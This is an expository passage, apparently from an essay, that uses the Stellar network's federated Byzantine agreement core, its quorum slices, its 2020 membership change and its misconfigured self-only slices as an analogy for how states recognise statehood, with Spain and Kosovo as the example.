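By that November the core depended less on the foundation. According to *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019), it consisted of 20 computers belonging to six organisations, and every slice had to include five of the six. The core would therefore have stopped if two organisations had gone silent, but contradictory decisions would have required at least four dishonest ones. If three are deleted, each slice still needs two of the remaining three, so any two quorums overlap. If a fourth is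 deleted, each slice needs only one of the remaining two, and two quorums may no longer overlap.

A seventh organisation joined the core in February 2020. *The Sum of Its Parts* (2020), which studied daily snapshots of the network from July 2019 to July 2020, found that the core's trust choices were briefly uneven. Within days, all the existing members had added the newcomer to their own sets. They held no admission vote like the UN's. The core kept growing over the year, apart from one disturbance.

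These figures are old, and the core may look different now. They do show that the core could change through separate decisions, which supports the reply. But it was still a core of seven, and a newcomer had no influence until existing members added it to their slices. This is similar to needing their votes, except that members can act at different times instead of deciding the matter all at once.

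Leaving the core is harder than adding to it. Suppose A, B and C stop trusting X and Y and want to rely on two other states, V and W, which trust only each other. If they switch while D, E and F stay with X and Y, the two blocs no longer have any member in common and can reach opposite decisions. To avoid this, A, B and C could replace X first and keep Y until D, E and F had also moved. In the meantime, any quorum that included a member of either bloc would still contain Y. The states don't need a formal vote to do this, but they do need to agree on who will replace whom and when. A state that is unhappy with the core and acts alone mainly risks cutting itself off.

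Overlap isn't guaranteed either. During the year that *The Sum of Its Parts* covers, a few computers on the network had slices containing only themselves. Each was therefore a quorum on its own and could make any decision without agreement from any other computer. The paper attributes this to a likely misconfiguration, and no other participant relied on these computers, so they probably did little harm. A government that trusts nobody else's judgment about statehood would also have a slice containing only itself, and might well have chosen it on purpose.

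Lokhava, Losa and colleagues (2019) expect the whole Stellar network to agree because the financial system is so interconnected. A bank wants the same record as the banks it deals with, and they want the same record as their own partners. The bank usually cares much less about which valid payment comes first than about having one record. States are interconnected too, through trade, flights and post, but governments often care more about what the answer is than about agreeing. Spain trades with 22 EU members that recognise Kosovo and has put up with the disagreement since 2008. It would have little reason to put France in its slice on this question, because then it could not decide on Kosovo without France.
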